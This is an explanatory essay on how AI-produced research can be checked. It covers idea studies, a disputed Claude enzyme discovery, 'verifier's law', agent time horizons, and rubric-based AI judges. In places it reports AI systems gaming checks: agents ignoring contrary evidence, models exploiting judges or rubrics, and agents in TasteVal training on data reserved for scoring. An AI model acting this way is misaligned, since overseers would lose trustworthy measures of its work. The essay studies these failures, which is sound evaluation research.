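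*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested whether those ratings held up once the ideas were carried out. It randomly assigned each of 43 experts an idea written by either another expert or the AI. Each participant spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper about it, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on all four measures: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. This erased the lead the AI's ideas had held as proposals, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

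The study is small, covers one field, and used a model from 2024, so it is a poor guide to how good AI's ideas are now. It is more useful as a warning about how hard ideas are to check. Expert reviewers read the proposals carefully but still preferred ideas that turned out to be no better. A reviewer reading a proposal can't see the experiment that shows the method doesn't work. Testing 43 ideas took over 4,300 hours of skilled work. Finding out whether the latest models have better ideas would take a similar amount of time, and by then there would be newer models.

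*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examined how AI research agents reached their conclusions in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains, from routine computing workflows to open-ended tests of hypotheses. In 68% of the runs, the agent ignored evidence it had collected. It revised its belief after contrary evidence in only 26%, and it rarely used several different tests to support the same conclusion. These problems persisted even when the researchers gave agents nearly complete examples of successful reasoning.

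These percentages show that checking only an agent's final answers can give a misleading picture of how it works. Suppose an agent guesses that a chemical is an acid and overlooks a test result that indicates otherwise, but the test was faulty and the guess was right. A checker with an answer key would pass the answer without noticing that the agent ignores test results, a habit that would matter a great deal on a question nobody knows the answer to. To notice the habit, somebody has to read the record of the run, which takes much longer than comparing an answer with a key. Human scientists ignore inconvenient evidence too, and these percentages don't show that agents do it more often.

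### One discovery, four claims

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes. The announcement stated or implied at least four claims, each of which needs a different kind of check: that the system exists, that its function is similar to CRISPR's, that it was new, and that AI deserves most of the credit.

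The existence of the gene group is the easiest part to confirm. Other biologists can look up the DNA sequences and see whether the same genes appear together in many organisms, which would make a database error or a coincidence unlikely. A computer can do most of this work, and it doesn't matter who did the original search.

Biologists have to run laboratory experiments to find out what the system does. They might put the genes into bacteria, disable them one at a time, and see what changes. A resemblance to CRISPR suggests which experiments to try first, but related enzymes can have quite different functions. Negative results are also hard to interpret, because a system that gives no protection against ten viruses may protect against an eleventh. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that the function was still unknown in early October.

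A literature search can't rule out that someone has already made a finding without publishing it. According to CNN, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by a team there, and that the team had shared this work with Claude. If Mestre is right, the system had already been found but not published. That would also make it more likely that the system is real, since two groups had found it.

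The claim about who deserves credit is the hardest for an outsider to check. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), *The New York Times* reported Anthropic's reply that Claude doesn't train on users' conversations and that the company's biology team can't read them. If that is accurate, it rules out two ways the Copenhagen work could have reached the agents, but it doesn't show how much people steered them. Checking that would require the complete record of the project, including who chose the databases, wrote the instructions, and decided which leads to drop.

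A rerun could provide some evidence. Researchers could give fresh agents the same databases and a neutral instruction, block access to anything published about the discovery, and count how often the agents find the system. Frequent success would show that the agents can find it without much guidance, but it wouldn't settle what happened the first time.

Headlines about an "AI discovery" often merge these claims, so evidence for one can look like evidence for all of them. The enzymes could be real but useless, or useful but found mostly by humans. The claim about credit is probably the most important of the four for forecasting what AI will do in science, but it has the weakest public evidence.

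### A cancer treatment nobody understands

Tao has proposed a thought experiment about relying on results that people can check but don't understand. An AI produces a cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, the large patient trial that usually precedes approval, but no human understands how the AI found it. Tao asks how comfortable people would be taking it.

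Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would welcome the treatment, and they have a good case. Doctors have often used treatments before knowing how they worked. They gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered, in 1971, how it relieves pain. A trial measures directly whether patients live longer, and knowing why wouldn't extend their lives any further. Someone with months to live could die while waiting for the explanation.

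The computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues in *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (2026) that defenders of understanding lose this debate if they accept that understanding is only a feeling in somebody's head, because a cure is obviously more important than a feeling. She is mainly concerned with what happens when something goes wrong. The AI might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. Somebody who understood the treatment would have a chance of noticing this, and could say which of the treatment's assumptions to re-examine if patients started to get worse.

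Repeating a trial helps catch treatments that passed by luck, but not those that passed because the trial measured the wrong thing. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 treatments, ten of which work. A trial typically has about a 90% chance of detecting a treatment that works and a 2.5% chance of passing a useless one by luck. Nine good treatments and about 25 useless ones would then pass, so a treatment that passed would have only a 27% chance of working. A second, independent trial with the same error rates would raise this to about 93%. But if the trials judge success by scans, a treatment that shrinks tumors without helping patients live longer will probably pass every time. Someone would have to suspect that scans were a poor measure of benefit before thinking to run a trial that measured survival instead.

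The formal certificate doesn't help much either, because it only proves something about a mathematical model of the disease. Ifeng's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给AI，危险可能很快到来* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers another talk in which Tao raised this problem. Tao considers the risk fairly manageable in pure mathematics, where formal tools can usually check the proofs, but he worries about drug development, power grids, air traffic control and chip design. In those fields, an AI's solution may be correct within the model and still exploit a difference between the model and the world.

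Hullman connects the opposing view, that accountability is unnecessary once a result has passed its checks, with an older ideal that evidence should be judged on its own, regardless of the scientist's identity and values. Hullman uses "accountability" to mean that somebody can describe what a claim rests on and respond when others challenge it. If a paper's listed authors can't explain it, readers have nobody to ask about it.

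Both sides are right about different decisions. A dying patient with few other options has good reason to take a treatment that passed a trial. A regulator deciding whether to approve it for decades of use in healthier people, or a researcher who wants to adapt it to another cancer, needs to predict what will happen in situations the trial didn't cover. Understanding how the treatment works is one of the few things that could help. Hullman's argument is therefore most persuasive where a check covers only part of what matters. It is weaker for mathematical proofs, where a check can cover every case, although someone still has to understand the statement being proved.

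### Verification debt

Researchers often use a result first and plan to check it later. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) call this postponed checking "verification debt" in *Managing Verification Debt*. The debt begins when somebody bases another claim or a decision on an unchecked idea, for instance by designing an experiment that makes sense only if the idea is right. The idea may well be correct, but people are relying on it before anyone has established that it is reliable.

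Mathematicians relied on results that were not fully proven long before they used AI. According to Huxiu, mathematicians announced the classification of finite simple groups in 1983, but filled a remaining gap only in 2004, with a 1,221-page proof. Other mathematicians used the theorem in the meantime, and it turned out to be true.

With AI, a researcher can go from a question to a list of mechanisms, an experimental design and an analysis in an afternoon, each building on the last, before checking any of them. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is 59%. For ten steps, it is 35%. Checking also becomes harder with time, because people forget which statements came from evidence and which the AI suggested. By then the argument feels familiar, and Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that researchers can mistake familiarity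 for understanding.

Checking everything would bring research to a halt, so Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that researchers keep a map of their claims, assumptions, sources and tests that records how each depends on the others and who has checked it. Before an important decision, such as starting an expensive experiment, a named person would either have the relevant claims checked or explicitly accept the risk. When a claim turns out to be wrong, the map shows what else needs rechecking. It can also expose circular arguments, in which several claims seem to support each other but none has independent evidence. AI agents could maintain most of the map, though Celik and Al-Hashimi want human experts to decide what counts as checked.

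This is a proposal, and nobody yet knows whether such maps save more work than they create. The word "debt" can also mislead, because a borrower knows how much they owe, but a researcher who skips a check doesn't know whether it would have taken an hour or a year, or whether it would have found anything. If the claim was right, they may never need to go back and check it. If it was wrong, it can be someone else who loses time, such as a laboratory that spends two years trying to build a gene editor from enzymes that turn out not to cut DNA.

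## Why AI improves fastest at work that is easy to check

Programs and proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check, and AI has improved fastest at producing them. Wei connects the two facts with "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". Nobody has a scale for either quantity, so "proportional" can't be literal, but the law still predicts which tasks AI will master first.

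### The five conditions

Wei lists five conditions that make it easier to train AI on a task:

1. **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. **Speed:** a checker can judge a solution in a few seconds.
3. **Scalability:** checkers can judge many solutions at the same time.
4. **Low noise:** the checker's verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
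5. **Continuous reward:** a checker can easily rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

Speed and scalability matter because training takes a huge number of attempts, and each one must be checked. Suppose a training run involves a million attempts and the developers can check 1,000 at a time. All the checking takes about 17 minutes if each check takes one second, but about 2.7 years if each takes a day.

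A continuous reward helps most when every attempt fails. A pass-or-fail reward would then teach the model nothing, but the share of tests each program passes can still show which attempt came closest. Most benchmarks only mark answers right or wrong. Wei points out that averaging many such results gives a continuous score, but the average doesn't show which of two wrong answers is better.

Here is how three tasks do on these conditions:

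| Condition | Competition problem with an answer key | Code change in a large project | Choice of a research direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Partly: people agree on whether tests pass, but less on whether code is good | No: experts can disagree even years later |
| Speed | Under a second | Often minutes for tests, longer for a human review | Months or years |
| Scalability | Yes | Yes for tests, no for reviewers | No: each direction needs its own project |
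| Low noise | Yes, for the final answer | Partly: tests pass many changes that maintainers would reject | No: a good direction can fail through bad luck |
| Continuous reward | No | Partly: the share of tests that pass | No: there is no agreed ranking |

Developers checking the code change have to choose between a fast check and an accurate one. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), AI agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Their code often worked, but people couldn't use it as it was because it had missing tests, bad formatting or poor overall quality. A maintainer would notice these problems but can't review a million attempts.

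The research direction does badly on every condition. Newsroom America cites it as work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. All the expert work in Si, Yang and Hashimoto's follow-up study would have produced only 43 noisy rewards for a training run.

Wei's main evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because hard-to-check benchmarks seldom become popular, so there are few cases in which AI could have disproved the law by solving one. Testing the law requires comparing progress on easy-to-check work with progress on hard-to-check work.

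### Training and run time

In training, an automatic check supplies the reward. A check can also help a trained model while it works on a task. An AI agent can write its own tests, run its program, fix whatever fails, and repeat until everything passes.

Wei's best example of the law, Google's AlphaEvolve, relies heavily on this kind of repetition. It can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons with sides of length one. AlphaEvolve generates many candidate solutions, scores them automatically, and tries to improve on the good ones. People want the solution to the specific problem, so what AlphaEvolve finds doesn't have to help with other problems.

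A simple model shows how much checking at run time can help. Suppose a project has 200 steps, and an agent gets each step right 98% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the project, the agent succeeds only $0.98^{200}$ of the time, or about 2%. Now suppose tests catch 19 of every 20 mistakes, and the agent fixes each one they catch. The chance of a lasting mistake falls from 2% to 0.1% per step, and the agent succeeds 82% of the time. The longest project it completes at least half the time grows from 34 steps to about 690, even though the agent is no better at getting a step right on the first try.

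Some tasks benefit from only one of these mechanisms. Developers can use an answer key to train a model on competition problems, but the model can't look at a key when it faces a new problem. An agent that has to reproduce an existing program can benefit from both mechanisms, because it can compare its program's output with the original's any number of times.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" means software engineering), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that much of AI's advantage on easily checked work comes from the agent checking its work as it runs. Greenblatt compares work the agent can check itself, work only its developers can easily check, and work that is hard for anyone to check. AI seems much better at the first kind than at the second, and the gap between the second and third is smaller. If that is right,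 an automatic reward in training helps, but the agent's ability to find its own mistakes helps more. Greenblatt bases this on an impression from using the models and doesn't measure either gap.

### Where progress sped up

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The others were METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and tested how well each curve predicted later results.

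For all of them except WeirdML, two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. (The time horizon was on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means steady doubling.) Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models. However, several other curves with accelerating growth also fitted well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

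The timing doesn't show which mechanism caused the acceleration, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning and to let models do more computing on each problem over the same few months. More reinforcement learning would strengthen the effect of checks in training, while more computing per problem would give models more room to check and correct their own work.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, although a program can score it too. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, so they can't keep testing and correcting their work. That fits the idea that checks at run time matter a lot. Epoch AI suggests another possible reason, that developers haven't focused their recent training on this kind of setup. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in speed hard to detect.

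None of the four measures focuses on hard-to-check work, so the analysis can't show whether progress there was slower.

### Months of work in one run

Greenblatt gave AI agents two software projects that would each take an estimated 3 to 30 person-years. The agents could easily check their progress on both. After one to two hours of written guidance from Greenblatt, they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, their program came close to matching a large commercial program, or beat it, in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. Greenblatt didn't reveal what the projects were, so outsiders can't check these estimates.

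Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026, models had a 50% time horizon of between one month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected it to be only four times as long, and the difference was one reason for predicting that AI research would be automated sooner. In the simple model above, tests that catch 19 out of 20 mistakes make the time horizon 20 times as long, and tests that catch 39 out of 40 make it 40 times as long. Greenblatt argues that beyond some point each doubling gets easier, because an agent that always recovers from its mistakes could finish a project of any length. But the mistakes that remain may be the hardest to catch.

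Easy checking helps less when a task needs new ideas, because repeated testing can show that an idea failed but doesn't supply a better one. Greenblatt also asked the agents to improve a piece of AI research that people had already optimized heavily. Checking the results was easy and took few resources, but the agents made only between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They mostly made small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which ones to pursue.

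The evidence from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, is easier to inspect. A model must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, and its version must match the original's output exactly on a set of tests, some of them hidden from the model. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for \$251. Epoch AI believes the same work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

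The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 scored highest on the benchmark, at 56%, but that every model failed the most complex tasks. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026). Models have probably seen the source code of many of the benchmark's programs in training, which could inflate their scores. But they rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on some they had partly memorized.

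MirrorCode's tasks aren't typical of software work, since most programming doesn't involve copying a finished program whose correct output is already known. They also differ from the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. In a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of those measurements, a METR employee wrote that MirrorCode had turned out not to represent METR's existing tasks well.

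### Are these tasks just easy to split up?

A commenter on Greenblatt's post offered a different explanation for the success on large projects. An unlimited supply of programmers could rebuild an existing program even if each worked on it for only a few days before a newcomer took over. Each newcomer could pick one failing test, see how the original program behaves, write the missing part, and rerun the tests to make sure nothing else broke. Nobody would need to understand the whole program.

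On this view, a project that takes one person a year may be a long series of tasks that take a few days each. The commenter proposed measuring how long each member of such a team would need to stay, and guessed that for Greenblatt's projects it might be a few days or a week. Searching for security holes is similar, since different people can look in different places. The commenter therefore expected AI, even with more training, to do less well on long tasks that are hard to hand over to newcomers.

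The flaws in AI's work fit this explanation. AI writes code that is hard to maintain and makes many mistakes in the parts that tests don't cover, as a team of newcomers probably would. Another commenter cited a C compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer) that Claude had written almost entirely on its own. The commenter said it was over 100,000 times slower than an ordinary compiler.

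Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought the horizon might well be only a few days if measured this way. But he argued that a short horizon on the new measure could have much larger effects than the same horizon on the old one. An AI that could match a team of people who each stay for a week might speed up AI research a lot, if the team needed no more than about 100 times the usual labor. AI agents may also be unusually good at handing work over, because they can quickly absorb a long written record of a project.

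Being easy to check also makes work easier to split up. The newcomers can work safely only because tests show when they have broken something. Without tests, each would have to understand much more of the program before changing a line. The commenter's explanation therefore still depends partly on easy checking, but it makes a different prediction about checkable tasks that nobody knows how to divide.

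One such task was proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. AI helped prove it in November 2026, and *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes the proof as one of two developments that alarmed many people in the industry. Mathematicians can check a proof, but they had failed to find one for more than 160 years, and it is hard to see how newcomers with a few days each could have done better. The proof also suggests that Greenblatt's condition about new ideas limits AI less now than it did in April, at least in mathematics. But this is only one case, and sometimes people can see how to split a problem into parts only after somebody has solved it.

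### A test on METR's tasks

A simple property might explain why AI does unusually well on certain tasks. One researcher looked for such a property in the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons, having GPT-5.4 examine each of the longer ones and answer about 25 questions, most of them yes-or-no. The questions included whether an agent could easily check its exact score, whether the task resembled common training exercises, and whether it met Greenblatt's conditions.

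The researcher then compared four models' success rates on each task with the rates predicted from their time horizons and the task's length. A task was unusually easy for AI if, for example, models succeeded 80% of the time when the prediction was 50%. The researcher wanted to know whether the unusually easy tasks shared any of the properties.

The three properties that the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one of those effects was in the wrong direction. Of the other properties, only whether an agent could solve the task by combining known approaches had a significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant, and on only one of three statistical measures.

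This is a weak test of whether automatic rewards in training matter, because a program can score every task in the collection, which leaves no tasks without automatic scoring for comparison. The result is somewhat stronger evidence against the run-time explanation, since the tasks did differ in whether an agent could check its own score. But GPT-5.4 may have misjudged some of the tasks' properties, and estimates of how long people need for a task are imprecise. The researcher still believes that AI is much stronger on some kinds of task than others, and suspects that similarity to training exercises and the chance to improve a solution gradually both matter.

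### Skill that carries over

Training AI on checkable tasks may also make it better at other work. Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-check work, partly because skill carries over and partly because ordinary training methods still work but take longer.

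The legal results show that AI can improve quickly at work people used to think required expert judgment, but not where the improvement came from. Developers also train models directly on such work, for example by scoring the models' output against written criteria. And a task has to be checkable to some degree to be included in a benchmark, so the legal work that is hardest to judge is probably missing from these results.

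Greenblatt is less optimistic about taste and judgment, meaning the ability to make good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward. He thinks models' judgment is improving much more slowly than their general ability to act as agents, and that it doesn't carry over well from one field to another. In fields without much reinforcement learning, he suspects most of the improvement comes from pretraining, the early stage when a model learns to predict text. He estimates progress from pretraining is two to three times slower than AI progress overall.

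These views lead to different forecasts of the gap. Suppose the time horizon on checkable tasks doubles every four months, and so grows 64-fold in two years. If harder-to-check work improves at the same rate but is two years behind, its horizon will stay 64 times shorter. If its horizon instead doubles every ten months, it will grow only about fivefold in two years, and the gap will become about 12 times wider over that period.

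### Observations that would separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the effect of training from that of checks at run time by giving the same model the same programming tasks under two conditions, one where it can run its program and tests as often as needed and one where it must submit its work without running anything. People would do the tasks under both conditions too, since they also rely on tests. Hidden tests would score all the work. If most of AI's advantage over people disappeared in the second condition, checks at run time would be the main explanation, but if most of it remained, training would be more likely.

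Testing the commenter's explanation requires some tasks that are easy to split up but hard to check, and others that are easy to check but hard to split up. A thousand old letters are easy to divide among translators, but checking a translation takes another good translator. A short formula that produces a given list of numbers is easy to check, but finding it may take one insight that splitting up the work would not supply. If AI does well on the letters but not the formula, relative to the time people need for each, that would support the commenter's explanation. The opposite result would suggest that easy checking matters even when nobody can split up the work.

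A developer could test whether skill carries over by training a copy of a model further on programming and mathematics alone, then having both versions write research proposals. Experts would then compare the proposals without knowing which version wrote each one. A clear win for the copy would suggest that some skill had carried over, though the experts might be rewarding better writing rather than better ideas. Somebody would have to do the proposed research to rule that out.

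## Ways to score work that has no answer key

A research proposal has no answer key, so evaluators need another standard to score it against, such as an expert's opinion, a written list of criteria, an answer that only the evaluator knows, or the eventual outcome. They can also split the work into parts that are easier to check. All of these are stand-ins for quality, and a model can sometimes score well on them without doing good work.

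### Expert ratings and blind comparisons

Philosophers have argued about free will for more than two thousand years, but they often agree on which arguments deserve an answer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of agreement to score reasoning about "conceptual questions", which have no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one. The dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. An AI model rates the same critiques and scores well if its ratings match the experts'.

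One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when the premise only reports what somebody believes. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critique objects that the second premise hides a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to. The same experts gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, gave the mistaken critique 0.9.

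Experts give each critique an overall rating and also rate how central the disputed point is to the position, how well the attack succeeds, whether the critique's claims are correct, how clear it is, how much irrelevant material it contains, and whether it sticks to one issue. A rating takes about 5 to 15 minutes for short texts. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that LMCA now has 2,140 ratings of 1,461 critiques. Even if all the texts were short, those ratings would take about 180 to 540 hours of expert work.

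The scoring formula also matters. Most of the critiques are weak, with an average overall rating of a little over 0.3. In the 2025 tests, a program that gave every critique that average would have had a smaller squared error than all but a few leading models, even though it couldn't tell a good critique from a bad one. As Epoch AI explains, the LMCA score is therefore the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

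To measure this noise, four to six people independently rated about 50 critiques and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. On a scale where 0 means identical ratings, individual raters differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 after it. GPT-5 differed from that average by 0.17. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because the final average includes their own ratings. Most large disagreements disappeared once people explained how they read the text. Raters also largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about its conclusion, which supports the idea behind the dataset.

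Agreement within such a small group doesn't show that the group is right. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques and was the only rater for most of them, so a model that copied Cooper's mistakes would score better than one that corrected them. Raters didn't see who had written a critique, but they could often tell when an AI model had. AI-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while long ones by the researchers are almost always strong, so a model could also score well by recognizing writing styles. METR included a test of judging philosophical arguments in its November 2026 update, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people.

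Raw agreement can also look better than it is. The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update* gives the example of two raters who assign papers to one of six journal tiers at random. They agree on one paper in six, although their ratings contain no information. Most agreement statistics therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_a$ is how often the raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a widely used statistic of this kind, can also treat a near miss as less serious than a wide one.

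The correction makes a large difference when raters choose between only two options, because they then agree half the time by chance. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and revise their scores. A researcher's preference counted as confirmed if it matched the scores of researchers in another pair, who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. With $p_e$ set to one half, the formula gives:

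| Preferences compared | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, before discussion | 53% | 0.06 |
| Researchers, after discussion, if strongly confident | 68% | 0.36 |
| The same, for proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale | 77% | 0.54 |
| Claude Fable 5, the best model, on the last group | 60% | 0.20 |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance. Baig and colleagues got a usable benchmark by keeping only the 92 comparisons in the last group, but this leaves out the close calls, where good judgment may be most valuable. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that the researchers could discuss the proposals but the models couldn't. The reply accepted this but argued that varying how much reasoning the models do is more principled.

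TASTE measures agreement with experts' preferences, but the projects experts prefer might not turn out better. In an earlier experiment by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, expert reviewers preferred AI-written ideas at first, but no longer did after other researchers had carried the ideas out.

### Rubrics and AI judges

A rubric replaces one vague judgment with several narrower ones. For a legal memo, the criteria might be that it cites the right law, mentions the filing deadline, and recommends a course of action. An AI judge can then apply the rubric to thousands of memos at little cost. This works if whoever writes the rubric can list in advance what good work contains and the judge can recognize those things.

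AI models increasingly write the rubrics and answer keys too, and they are worse at that than at judging. In August 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested both skills on the same material. In one experiment, models saw a list of 15 words and a rule, such as that a word must contain a double letter. They either judged individual words or listed all the words that fit the rule. The researchers scored the lists with

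$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct items listed}}{\text{items listed} + \text{items that belong on the list}}.$$

If six words fit the rule and a model lists four words, three of them correct, it scores 0.6. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model tested, scores for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77. Scores for listing were lower, rising from 0.26 to 0.48.

The gap was wider for programs. Models that were fairly good at judging whether a program was correct wrote tests that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, because the tests included requirements nobody had asked for. The models understood the word rules, and could write a rule as a short program almost perfectly when Chen and colleagues asked them to, but they had trouble working out everything the rule implied.

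These models had to answer without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, the gap on the word rules nearly vanished. Reasoning helped less with writing tests, where it shrank the gap for a Claude Opus model from 0.27 to 0.10 but didn't help GPT-5.1.

Leaving out an acceptable answer is a particularly hard mistake to catch, because a reviewer can question an item on the list but may never think of one that is missing. Models noticed wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Such mistakes also damage training. Training a model with an AI-written answer key for the word rules reduced its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points compared with using a complete key. On a synonym task, the loss was 18.5 points, though the dictionary used to measure it leaves out some valid synonyms.

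Chen and colleagues ran sets of tests on a program known to be correct and discarded any set that rejected it. The remaining sets rejected at most 5% of correct programs, compared with 58% to 92% before filtering, but only 5% to 39% of the sets remained. Using a working program to correct the tests' expected results saved several times as many sets. The experiments didn't cover rubrics for essays or research. Those rubrics probably have the same weakness, and it would be harder to detect because nobody has a complete list of good qualities to compare them with. A critic who raises an excellent point that the rubric's author never considered may get no credit for it.

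A judge can score work badly even with a good rubric. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used LMCA's ratings to test and train Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model. Before training, the model gave scores of at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the AI-written critiques that experts considered nearly worthless, but to only 10% of equally bad human-written ones. It may have mistaken fluent writing for good reasoning, although the AI-written critiques were also partly chosen because they had misled other AI judges. After training, it rated none of the bad critiques that highly. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't just memorized phrases. But the researchers expect that a model trained to score well with this judge would learn to exploit its other weaknesses.

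In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write fiction. With a fixed rubric, the judge's scores rose almost to the maximum, but a separate comparison showed that the stories had stopped improving early in training.

Results improved with a judge that compares stories in pairs and a rubric that changes during training. The judge is a copy of the original model. For each criterion, a story's reward is the share of the other stories it beats. If the model writes eight stories and one beats five of the other seven, that story's reward is 5/7. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion makes up half of the reward and the older ones split the other half equally, so with four criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. By the time the model has learned to exploit one criterion, much of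 its reward depends on a different one.

The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The method also raised the score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, by 14.6%. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so that result is weaker evidence than the readers' preferences. A story can be better than a small model's without being good, and pairwise comparison can't show that all eight stories are bad. It also requires more judgments, since eight stories make 28 pairs for each criterion. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn from its own judgments about work with no right answer, at least for a while.

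### Tasks with a hidden answer

An evaluator can compute a score for some tasks that look open-ended to the model doing them. For example, someone choosing data to train a language model has many options and no list of right choices. But an evaluator can train a model on the chosen data and measure how well it predicts text it hasn't seen.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight tasks of this kind to measure "experimental research taste", meaning skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent writes the code, runs it on a single AI chip and reports the results. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so the tested model's own programming skill has little effect on its score. After each experiment, the model sees how well its solution did on one set of data, but its final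 score comes from another set that it never sees. A run ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours in total.

Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same coding agent and without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and models were compared with the best attempt. If the best expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model was twice as efficient. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model run cost \$282, compared with \$9,123 for an expert.

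The measured rate of progress depends on whether the evaluator scores efficiency or the quality of the final result. By Jaffe and Sherburn's estimate, leading models' efficiency has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. This can happen because improvements get harder to find as a run goes on. Suppose an expert's solution scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that is 0.1 ahead throughout reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so it is twice as efficient, but its final score of 1.1 is only 10% better.

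An answer is hard to game as long as it stays hidden. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor search every run for cheating and checked by hand whatever it flagged. The most common violation was training on data that the rules reserved for measuring progress. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the current leading models. The researchers also keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train on them, but this prevents outsiders from judging how realistic the tasks are.

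A task with a computable answer must leave out much of what makes research hard. TasteVal supplies the problem, so it can't measure whether a model would choose one worth solving. Most researchers also have no reliable score to consult as they work. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. That drop could be due to chance because there were only four tasks, and the experts had been able to see their scores.

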